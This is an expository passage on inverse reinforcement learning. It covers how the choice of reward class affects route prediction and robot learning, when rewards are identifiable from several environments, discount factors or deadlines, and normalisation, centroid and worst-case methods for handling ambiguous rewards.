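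They compared the classes in nine metropolitan areas, training on trips from some dates and testing on 360,000 from others. These are the results for car trips with their best learning method:

| Reward class | Routes predicted exactly | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 45.5% | 3.93 |
| Neural network | 46.3% | 3.59 |
| One reward per turn | 49.3% | 26.75 |
| Network plus one reward per turn | 50.3% | 2.88 |

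With so many test trips, the standard error of each percentage is below 0.1 points, so the differences in accuracy are much larger than sampling noise. The reward class also mattered much more than which of the better learning methods was used. For the largest class, the best method beat the next best by only 0.23 points.

The turn rewards alone rank second on accuracy but last, by a wide margin, on likelihood. A designer would therefore have preferred this class to the network if judging by accuracy, but rejected it if judging by likelihood. Accuracy depends only on which route has the highest reward, while likelihood also depends on the probabilities the model assigns to routes. The rankings probably differ because all the models start from hand-tuned travel costs. The linear class and the network can rescale those costs to match how consistently people choose the best route. The turn rewards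 could do so only by changing millions of values at once, which a penalty on the values' absolute size discourages.

The experiment compared four designs and did not search for the best size. The network always had two hidden layers of 18 units, and the penalty on the turn rewards was always the same strength. The researchers then trained only the largest design on the worldwide driving data, which took the equivalent of 1.4 years on a single GPU. The largest design raised the share of exactly predicted routes from 42.8% to 49.6%.

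Some of the turn rewards correct errors in the map. In Nottingham, the data marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate is never closed. With a separate reward for every turn, the model learned a large positive reward there, which cancelled the mistaken penalty but doesn't mean that drivers like passing the gate. Changing the weight on a general feature to correct this error would also have affected other private roads.

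The paper calls the inverse problem ill-conditioned and relies on regularisation to choose a solution. Because the system has a separate reward for each turn, it can represent any shaping term, which without discounting is $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ for moving from road segment $s$ to segment $s'$. With about 200 million segments, roughly 200 million of the 360 million directions are unidentifiable. The researchers also require every reward to be zero or negative, which limits how far the rewards can move in these directions but does not generally determine their values.

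This ambiguity is mostly harmless for route planning. The shaping terms add up to $\Phi(\text{destination})-\Phi(\text{origin})$ on every route, so they don't affect which route is best, even if a road closes. The override on the two-lane road was different because it changed where an action led without changing the action's reward.

A new bridge would have no learned turn rewards, so the system would have to score it using the network alone. If the learned rewards elsewhere contained shaping terms, those terms would no longer cancel on routes over the bridge. The penalty makes large shaping terms less likely, but it relies on the assumption that most turn rewards are zero.

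Google's researchers tested models outside the regions where they had trained them, and accuracy dropped. They attribute the drop to local preferences. It could also occur if each model had learned quirks of its region's map data, and the test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The three driving applications differ in how much data they had for each parameter:

| Application | Reward parameters | Training demonstrations | Demonstrations per parameter |
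|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh taxis | 22 | about 1,850 trips | 84 |
| Las Vegas planner | about 88,700 | about 109,000 scenes | 1.2 |
| Google Maps | about 360 million | 110 million trips | 0.3 |

The demonstrations aren't equivalent, since a Google car trip covers about 100 road segments and a Las Vegas scene lasts 11 seconds. Still, the simple formula for estimation error isn't useful when there are more parameters than trips, and the Google system depends on its penalty to prevent overfitting.

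### Robots and trial and error

Robotics researchers often design a few features by hand and revise them when the robot behaves badly. Bobu and colleagues, for example, used three features in their experiments with a robot arm. For a baseline in their study of four simulated robots, Baimukashev and colleagues tried several sets of hand-designed features and kept the best.

| Robot | Raw state variables | Best hand-designed set | Automatically selected set |
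|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,681 | 1,095 | 2,236 |
| Hopper | 1,222 | 975 | 2,110 |
| Walker2d | 1,157 | 1,233 | 3,108 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,923 | 4,991 | 5,514 |

The numbers are average returns under the true reward. The hand-designed features did worse than the raw state variables on two robots and barely better on the other two. This is weak evidence against expert design, because the returns varied a lot between runs and researchers proposing an automatic method have little incentive to perfect a manual one. But it suggests that a few rounds of trial and error don't reliably find good features.

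Automatic selection can overfit too, by choosing features that only happen to correlate with the demonstrations. Baimukashev and colleagues guarded against this by using cross-validation and by adding trajectories from a poorly trained robot, which they scored low. A designer working in a simulator can also test each feature set against the true reward. Real tasks don't provide a true reward for this test, so a designer who tries many feature sets until the robot seems to behave correctly may choose one that works only in the situations she watched.

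### Economic models of choice

Economists estimate rewards from behaviour in a field called dynamic discrete choice. Kang's equivalence proof shows that the field's standard model makes the same predictions as the soft-optimal model. But economists prefer smaller reward classes because they have a different goal. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), economists mainly want to predict the effects of new policies, while machine-learning researchers mainly want to train agents.

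Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars heavily, with little variation over time. Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 study that estimated Danish consumers' preferences under those taxes and then simulated different ones. It found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher fuel tax could benefit most Danes, raise revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. Held-out data from the old tax system can't test this prediction directly, because nobody has observed the new system.

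Economists therefore restrict the reward in advance. Common restrictions are a formula with fewer parameters than the policy has independent action probabilities, and a normalisation, which fixes the reward of one action in each state. Rawat and Rust warn that a reward with the wrong normalisation can fit behaviour perfectly and still mispredict the effects of a change. Using few parameters isn't enough either, as we saw earlier with the single progress feature.

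Practitioners also keep reward classes small to limit computation. A popular method first estimates the policy from the data, so that it doesn't have to solve the decision problem again for each trial set of weights. With $K$ features, it solves $K+1$ systems of linear equations, each with one equation per state. Each added feature adds another system, which takes a lot of computation to solve when there are many states.

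Some newer methods use a neural network to approximate the value function, which they need to calculate behaviour, but keep a short formula for the reward. The network can then grow with the data without making the reward class larger. Other recent work allows neural networks for the reward itself.

Economists sometimes leave no reward parameters free. In a 2025 study of professional tennis that Rawat and Rust cite, the server's reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. The researchers treated this reward as known, so they could use the players' choices to infer what the players believed about the effects of different serves. This works in tennis because the rules define winning, but few tasks have such a clear reward.

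### What the usual rules protect against

These cases suggest starting from domain knowledge, comparing nested reward classes on held-out demonstrations, stopping when the fit no longer improves, and preferring weights that people can interpret.

Domain knowledge keeps out irrelevant features, so the learner needs fewer demonstrations and has fewer accidental correlations to exploit. It can't supply a feature that nobody has thought of, and a designer would be unlikely to list an open gate in Nottingham as a feature. It also doesn't prevent ambiguity. For example, sorting roads by type, speed and lanes is sensible, but it produced redundant weights.

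Held-out demonstrations can reveal overfitting but not ambiguity, as in the two-lane road example. They can also show that a larger class captures something a smaller one misses, but not that the larger class is complete. The choice of what to hold out matters too, because random trips test prediction on familiar roads, while trips from the months after a bridge opens would test whether the reward still works on the changed network.

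Stopping when the fit levels off helps protect against ambiguity. In a linear class, a feature that adds an unidentifiable direction adds no new policies, so it can't improve the best achievable likelihood. A designer who adds features one at a time and keeps only those that improve this likelihood will therefore never keep a feature that adds an unidentifiable direction. On the two-lane road, she would keep "switches" and reject "stays in A".

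This protection can fail. A designer who happened to try "stays in A" before "switches" would keep it, reach a perfect fit and stop with the wrong reward. Adding features in batches or fitting a large class all at once can also introduce ambiguity alongside a real improvement. And the fit may never level off. Google's largest class was the best of the four, so the comparison gave no reason to stop there.

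Readable weights help people catch absurd results. If a taxi model assigned a positive reward to hard left turns, an engineer would investigate. But a plausible weight can still be wrong, like the 0.90 that a missing feature produced in the earlier example with 400 choices.

### Small readable classes or large penalised ones

Supporters of small classes want people to be able to understand and change a reward. Baimukashev and colleagues call their rewards "transparent" because each feature's contribution is explicit, and "amendable" because a user can adjust a weight. They changed one weight in the HalfCheetah reward and retrained the robot, which raised its average forward speed from 0.12 to 0.17 or lowered it to 0.09, depending on the direction of the change. The demonstration is modest because speeds varied by around 0.1 to 0.2 within each setting. Baimukashev and colleagues also argue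 that small rewards are easier to learn from limited data. Economists also favor small classes because they want to measure how a policy affects people's welfare as well as predict what people will do.

Supporters of large reward classes reply that designers can't write down everything that matters. Wulfmeier and colleagues introduced deep networks to overcome the limits of weighted sums of hand-selected features. Phan-Minh and colleagues complain that tuning a driving score by hand is painstaking and that fixing one behaviour often breaks another. Google's researchers wanted inverse reinforcement learning to gain from larger models and data sets, as other areas of machine learning have.

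Much of this disagreement is about what the reward will be used for. The Google results strongly favour the large class for predicting routes on a known road network with millions of recorded trips. They don't show that it recovers travellers' values better, and part of its advantage comes from correcting errors in the map. The taxi results show that better features can improve a small class a good deal, so a comparison with one linear class doesn't establish how well linear classes can do.

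A large reward class can still be readable. Google's researchers found map errors by looking up the turns with the largest learned rewards, which was possible because each parameter belongs to a particular place and the penalty tends to leave most of them at zero. A network's 144,000 weights provide no such list of places to inspect, although there are 2,500 times fewer of them. Adding penalised turn rewards to a general reward therefore improves accuracy and also shows engineers where the general reward fails, so they can decide whether to fix the map, add a feature or leave the correction in place.

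## Can a reward class be enlarged without losing identifiability?

A reward class can be enlarged without losing identifiability if the observer also sees the demonstrator act in a suitably different environment. Two environments can be enough to identify the full reward table up to a constant, and therefore every smaller linear class as well. Without such data, an observer can single out one reward in a large class only by making an assumption about the demonstrator that may be wrong.

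### Adding the blocked road

On the two-lane road, the class with three features left a line of perfect fits. Suppose the observer also watches the driver on the road where a lane-keeping system stops her from leaving the left lane, and the designer enlarges the class again so that the reward for each of the four state-action pairs can be set independently.

In the blocked left lane, both actions lead to the same place, so the log-odds of staying equal the difference between the immediate rewards. They are 1, so the reward in the left lane is exactly 1 higher for staying than for switching. On the original road, switching takes her from the left lane to the right, but her log-odds of staying are still 1. The immediate rewards already account for all of this, so the two lanes must have equal value. Her log-odds of 1 in the right lane then show that the reward there is also 1 higher for staying.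 Since the lanes have equal value, the reward for staying must be the same in both. The reward is therefore $c$ for staying and $c-1$ for switching, for some constant $c$.

Class 3 contains no constant reward except zero, because switching from B collects two features and switching from A collects only one. The two roads together therefore identify its weights exactly, as (0, −1, 0).

The intersection rule extends to several environments. Each environment has its own set $K$ of reward changes that leave the policy unchanged, and a change goes undetected only if it belongs to all of these sets. With two environments and a feature span $F$, the unidentifiable directions are the members of $K_1\cap K_2\cap F$. Adding features can only enlarge this intersection, while adding environments can only shrink it. If $K_1\cap K_2$ contains only constants, adding features cannot create any other unidentifiable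 direction.

### When two environments are different enough

Cao and colleagues call two environments value-distinguishing if the equation

$$w(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)w(s')=\tilde w(s)-\tilde\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde T(s'|s,a)\tilde w(s')$$

can hold for every state and action only when $w$ or $\tilde w$ is constant. The two sides are shaping terms in the two environments, so the condition means that the environments share no shaping term except a constant. If a soft-optimal demonstrator has the same reward in both, her two policies then determine it up to a constant. With $n$ states and $m$ actions there are $nm$ equations for $2n$ unknown potentials, so the condition usually holds if the actions have sufficiently varied effects.

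Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a test that a computer can run. Let $T^i_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots&\vdots\\ I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_m}&I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_m}\end{pmatrix}=2n-1.$$

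They extend the test to any number of environments and to linear reward classes. In 100 pairs of randomly generated environments with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always the required 35. A pair of 100-cell grids that differed only in how often the agent slipped also passed. The experiments assume that the observer knows the demonstrators' policies, so they don't show how many demonstrations the method needs.

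That number can be large when the environments are similar. Suppose the lane-keeping system works only one time in a hundred. The driver's choices then reveal her position on the line of perfect fits only about a hundredth as strongly, and the observer needs well over 10,000 times as many decisions to locate it equally precisely. Cao and colleagues accordingly advise checking that the linear system is well conditioned, by comparing its largest singular value with its second smallest. (The smallest is always zero, because of the constants.)

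Errors in the transition probabilities can also make the rank test give the wrong answer. Rolland and colleagues prove that the test's conclusion is correct if the second-smallest singular value, computed from the estimated matrices, exceeds $\varepsilon\sqrt{2m}\max(\gamma_1,\gamma_2)$, where $\varepsilon$ bounds the error of each matrix in the spectral norm. For the two roads, that singular value is about 0.139, so the conclusion holds for $\varepsilon$ up to 0.077.

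### Discount factors and deadlines

The second environment can have the same dynamics if the demonstrator discounts the future differently. A driver with our driver's reward and a discount factor of 0.5 would still stay in the left lane with probability 0.731. The misleading fit at $t=-0.2$ predicts 0.495 for her, so her behaviour would rule it out. Rolland and colleagues show that two known discount factors identify the reward up to a constant exactly when only constant potentials have the same expected next value under every action. The two-lane road meets this condition because staying and switching lead to different lanes. The main limitation is that the discount factors must be known, and an observer rarely has independent evidence of how heavily somebody discounts the future.

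A deadline, which earlier settled the ambiguity in Class 3, is easier to observe than a second environment. Cao and colleagues prove that it can replace the second environment if the reward function doesn't change over time and the observer knows what the demonstrator receives at the end. Suppose the driver starts in the left lane and makes exactly two decisions, with no reward afterwards. On the last decision only the immediate rewards matter, so log-odds of staying of 1 in each lane show that staying earns 1 more than switching. On the first decision her log-odds of staying are also 1, so the lanes are equally valuable with one decision left, and staying must earn the same in both. This again identifies the full reward table up to a constant.

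In a deterministic environment, if the agent can wait in the starting state and can reach every other state within $d$ moves, any deadline of at least $d+1$ decisions is sufficient for identifiability. However, the observer needs many short trajectories instead of one long one.

### What no environment can reveal

Some preferences don't affect behavior in any environment. Rolland and colleagues call a variable exogenous if its next value depends only on its current one, like the weather on the driver's route. They prove that if the state includes such a variable, no number of demonstrators is enough to identify the full reward table, even if the weather follows different patterns in their environments.

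The driver's actions never affect the weather, so for any reward that depends only on the weather, one can solve for a potential that generates it in each environment. Every such reward is therefore a shaping term everywhere, and a driver who loves sunshine drives exactly like one who hates it. This ambiguity is harmless as long as the weather stays outside the agent's control, but a system that used the reward to choose when or where to travel would need the driver's actual weather preference.

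Rolland and colleagues therefore also ask when demonstrations in two environments are enough to predict behaviour in a third. They find that $K_1\cap K_2$ must lie inside $K_3$, so that no ambiguity left by the first two environments affects behaviour in the third. They tested this on a grid with 400 states, where a random wind pushes the agent. The reward stayed unidentifiable however many demonstrators they added, but with four demonstrators, each under a different wind pattern, every reward consistent with the demonstrations gave the right policy under new wind patterns. They conjecture that the number of demonstrators needed is connected to the number of wind directions, which was also four.

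Their other example is a model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates. With 400 states and two environments, the required rank is 799 but the actual rank is 552, which leaves 248 independent reward changes that can't be detected in either environment. Restricting the reward to three features (sales, capital after depreciation, and investment) makes the weights exactly identifiable. The restriction works because the true reward in the model is a weighted sum of these features. If real firms cared about something else, the weights would still be identifiable but wrong.

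### Choosing the tasks

An observer who can design the tasks can make them differ, rather than relying on two environments that happen to. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a strictly optimal demonstrator whose reward depends only on the state and lies between −1 and 1. Each task adds a known reward to the demonstrator's own, such as a payment for finishing a job.

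In their procedure, she chooses in every state between staying there forever and moving to a reference state, whose reward they set to zero. If she stays, her own reward for the state plus the task's known added reward is at least zero, and if she leaves, it is at most zero. Each choice halves the range of possible rewards for that state, and the next task's added reward splits the remaining range in half. The search runs in all states at once, so seven demonstrations determine every reward to within 0.01, whether there are ten states or 10,000. Each demonstration here shows her choice in every state, far more than a single trip would.

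The known payments also provide a unit of measurement, because the demonstrator weighs her own rewards against amounts the observer knows. Without such payments, a strictly optimal demonstrator normally reveals only inequalities.

If the tasks come from outside, the agent can still learn from its mistakes. It keeps an ellipsoid that contains all the weights still possible and acts optimally for the weights at its centre. When its policy falls short by more than $\varepsilon$, the human demonstrates, and the agent discards the half of the ellipsoid that the demonstration contradicts. With $d$ weights and suitably scaled features, Amin and colleagues prove that this happens at most

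$$2d(d+1)\log\frac{4\sqrt d}{\varepsilon}$$

times. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is about 100 mistakes for three features and 2,400 for 15. They also prove that, in the worst case, no method can avoid a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to $d$, so a larger class has a price here even though it isn't a price in identifiability. The agent may also stop making mistakes without ever identifying the reward. If the same task returns every day, it can simply copy the first demonstration.

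Changing the payments while the dynamics stay fixed does not remove the ambiguity caused by shaping. Amin and colleagues show that if some weighted sum of the features has the same total under every policy, an observer cannot learn how much the demonstrator values that sum, whatever the payments. Pure shaping has this property. An observer who charged the two-lane driver a range of tolls for switching still could not tell which point on the line of perfect fits is her true reward. Blocking a lane once would be enough to identify it, because that changes the dynamics.

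### When the new environment changes the demonstrator

These results assume that the demonstrator has the same reward and follows the same behaviour model in every environment, but a new environment might change either.

Suppose the lane-keeping system makes the driver careless, so that $\lambda$ is 2 on the blocked road instead of 1. She then stays in the left lane 62% of the time. An observer who assumes that $\lambda$ is still 1, and combines this with her behaviour on the original road, infers a penalty of 0.5 for leaving the left lane and 1.5 for leaving the right, when both are actually 1. A warning sound when she tries to leave the left lane would cause a similar error in the other direction. If the class has no feature for the sound, the observer would mistake her dislike of it for a dislike of leaving the lane.

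The extra data do offer some protection. The two roads supply four log-odds, one for each lane on each road, and the full table has only three unknowns apart from the constant, so the observer can use the fourth log-odds as a check. This is why, in the theorem of Cao and colleagues, a reward consistent with both policies either is unique up to a constant or does not exist. In the careless driver's case, the inferred reward predicts that she stays in the right lane of the blocked road with probability 0.650, and the true figure is 0.622. But detecting a gap of this size takes more than a thousand decisions in that lane, and she soon moves left and never comes back. Letting $\lambda$ differ between the roads would use up the fourth log-odds and leave nothing to check. A third environment would supply more checks.

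The objection is more serious when the demonstrators are different people, because their rewards may differ too. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one demonstrator while her environment changes over time, as happens naturally in economics. They also acknowledge that people do not follow the soft-optimal model exactly, and state that their results extend to any strongly convex replacement for the entropy bonus. That extension needs qualifying, because the penalty on squared probabilities discussed earlier is strongly convex, and an agent subject to it can give an action zero probability. The observer then has only an inequality for that action.

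### Fixing the reward of one action

Without a second environment, an observer can use the economists' normalisation, for example by assuming that doing nothing earns zero reward in every state. With $n$ states, this assumption fixes the $n$ numbers that behaviour does not determine.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) generalises the idea in a method called GenPQR. The analyst chooses a reference policy $\mu$ and a function $g$, and requires that in each state

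$$\sum_a\mu(a|s)\,r(s,a)=g(s).$$

If $\mu$ always takes the same action, this fixes the reward of that action. If $\mu$ is uniform and $g$ is zero, the rewards in each state must sum to zero.

GenPQR first estimates the demonstrator's policy, which is an ordinary classification problem. It then solves

$$Q(s,a)=\log\pi(a|s)-g(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\sum_{a'}\mu(a'|s')Q(s',a')$$

by repeated regression, and returns $r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\sum_{b}\mu(b|s)Q(s,b)+g(s)$. For the two-lane driver with zero reward for staying, $\log\pi$ is −0.313 for staying and −1.313 for switching. The equation gives $Q=-3.13$ for staying and −4.13 for switching, so the reward for switching is −1, which is correct.

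Other normalisations give other rewards. All the rewards in this table fit her behaviour on the original road perfectly:

| Action with zero reward | Stay in A | Switch from A | Stay in B | Switch from B | Predicted "stay" in the blocked lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0.731 |
| Switching | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.731 |
| Heading for the left lane | 0 | −1.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.870 |

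Fixing the reward for switching works because it only adds a constant to this driver's true reward. Fixing the reward for heading left gives the wrong answer, and the analyst can't detect the error from the data. Even the normalisation that fixes the reward for switching is right only for this driver. The driver with true weights of (−3.8, −2.8, −3.6) behaves identically on the original road, so the method returns the same reward for her and predicts a probability of 0.731, when the correct value is 0.310.

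*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that the choice of normalisation does not affect comparisons between policies in the original environment. The choice matters when the analyst changes the dynamics or the discount factor, or interprets the rewards themselves as preferences.

A normalisation can also be estimated from data. Suppose a second data set records how good the outcome was in each state, but not the actions. If the people in it behave like the demonstrator, the average outcome in each state gives $g$, and the demonstrator's policy serves as $\mu$. In simulations with 20 actions and 5,000 such trajectories, the mean squared error of the learned reward was 0.210, compared with 0.443 for GenPQR with a fixed action. With 100 trajectories, the two errors were about equal. The fixed action's true reward was zero in these simulations,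 so they measure the precision gained from the extra data, not the error caused by a wrong normalisation.

A correct normalisation can still lead to large errors if the demonstrator rarely takes the reference action. The error bound for GenPQR contains the factor $\sqrt{\max_{s,a}\mu(a|s)/\pi(a|s)}$, which is 10 for an action the demonstrator takes 1% of the time. The problem is severe for DeepPQR, an earlier method that learns from the reference action alone. With 40 actions, its error rose above 4, while the error of GenPQR, which learns from all the actions, stayed below 0.5.

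### State-only rewards, sparsity and priors

A single demonstrator can be enough to identify a reward that depends only on the state. Rolland and colleagues point out that two discount factors identify an action-dependent reward under the same condition. But restricting the reward to states only adds an assumption, rather than information as a second discount factor does. The assumption is false for the two-lane driver, who dislikes an action. No state-only reward fits her, and the best-fitting one is a constant.

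Sparsity penalties favour rewards with few non-zero weights, usually by penalising the sum of the weights' absolute values. On the line of perfect fits in Class 3, this sum is smallest at the true weights (0, −1, 0), so the penalty recovers the driver's reward exactly. With the full table, the same penalty doesn't distinguish the true rewards (0, −1, 0, −1) from the misleading ones in the last row of the table above (0, −1.9, 0.1, 0), because both have two non-zero entries whose absolute values sum to 2. The penalty worked in Class 3 because the designer had supplied "switches" as a single feature, and so had already guessed what a simple preference looks like.

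A Bayesian prior makes the assumption explicit, but a prior that looks neutral may not be. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) prove that the common choice of giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 can favour some policies over others. On the two-lane road, if the four rewards are uniform on this range and the driver is strictly optimal, always heading left and always heading right are each the best policy with probability 34%, always switching with 29%, and always staying in the current lane with only 3%. Always staying is rarely best because, at a discount factor of 0.9, a small advantage of one lane is enough to make moving there worthwhile.

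### Planning with the centre of the feasible set

An engineer can accept the ambiguity and, without identifying the true reward, choose the policy that does best on average over all the rewards that fit the data. Lazzati and Metelli observe that this requires only the average reward. A fixed policy's value is linear in the reward, so its average value over many rewards equals its value under their average.

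The feasible set is unbounded, so it must first be cut down to a finite region. This can be done by limiting the size of the value function and of each action's advantage, instead of limiting the rewards. In the original environment, every policy the demonstrator might follow then has the same volume of rewards, which removes the bias of the uniform prior. The volumes may not be equal in a new environment.

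The average over this region, called the reward centroid, has a simple formula. If the demonstrator is strictly optimal, the centroid is 1 for the action she takes in each state she visits and 0 for the other actions there. In states she doesn't visit, it is the same for every action, 1 divided by the number of actions. If she is instead soft-optimal and can reach every state, it is $\log\pi(a|s)$, up to scale and an additive constant.

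The engineer can estimate the centroid from demonstrations alone. In the strictly optimal case, $\log(k/\delta)/p$ trajectories are enough to find it exactly with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $k$ is the number of states the demonstrator visits and $p$ is the probability that a trajectory includes the least-visited of them. With 20 states, $p=0.05$ and $\delta=0.05$, that is 120 trajectories. Lazzati and Metelli also prove that the best policy under the centroid is optimal under the true reward in the original environment. They don't prove this for new environments, where the method is meant to be useful.

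There is reason for doubt, because $\log\pi(a|s)$ is the reward that earlier made a car brake at the same distance on ice as on dry roads. Lazzati and Metelli plan without an entropy bonus, so their policy can respond to new dynamics, but it still earns reward for repeating the demonstrator's actions, and that reward includes no penalty for collisions. In their simulations, they recorded a demonstrator on a 10-by-10 grid and then reversed the effect of every arrow, so that "right" moved the agent left. The resulting policy tended to repeat the demonstrated actions in the cells where she had taken them, much like a policy designed to copy her behaviour, which is a mistake if she pressed "right" because she wanted to go right.

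### Guarding against the worst case

A more cautious engineer can choose whatever does least badly under the least favourable reward that fits. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define a loss $L(r,x)$ for making choice $x$ when the true reward is $r$, and pick the $x$ that minimises

$$\max_{r\in\mathcal R}L(r,x),$$

where $\mathcal R$ is the set of rewards consistent with the data. The minimum is itself useful, because it tells the engineer how wrong the choice could be.

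Suppose she wants to predict how often the two-lane driver will choose "stay" in the blocked lane. Along the line of perfect fits, the probability can be anything between 0 and 1, so the robust answer is 0.5, with an error of up to 0.5. If she assumes that no reward exceeds 2 in absolute value, the range narrows to between 0.66 and 0.88, and the robust answer is 0.77, with an error of at most 0.11. With a limit of 10, the range is 0.13 to 0.99. These error bounds hold only if the true rewards are within the limit, and a limit of 2 excludes the other driver, whose correct probability is 0.310.

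Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, applies this approach to estimating how much better one policy is than another under the demonstrator's reward. It accepts demonstrations as well as judgements about which of two trajectories or policies is better. It computes the largest and smallest differences in expected return under rewards consistent with these data, then reports their midpoint as its estimate and half the distance between them as the worst-case error.

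Lazzati and Metelli prove that both numbers are accurate to within $\varepsilon$ after on the order of $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\xi^2)$ demonstrations, up to logarithmic factors, for $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps. The guarantee requires that some reward satisfy every constraint by a margin of at least $\xi$. No reward can do this if the engineer assumes the demonstrator is exactly optimal, so she has to allow for some suboptimality.

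They illustrated the method on a small simulated road where a person called Alice values three kinds of object at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The algorithm received one demonstration, two policy comparisons and three trajectory comparisons, along with the exact policies and transition probabilities. The true difference between the two policies was 0.39, but rewards consistent with the feedback put it anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL returned the midpoint, 0.20, with a worst-case error of 0.82. Picking an arbitrary consistent reward could have produced an error as large as 1.64. The range includes both signs, so the feedback didn't establish which policy Alice prefers.
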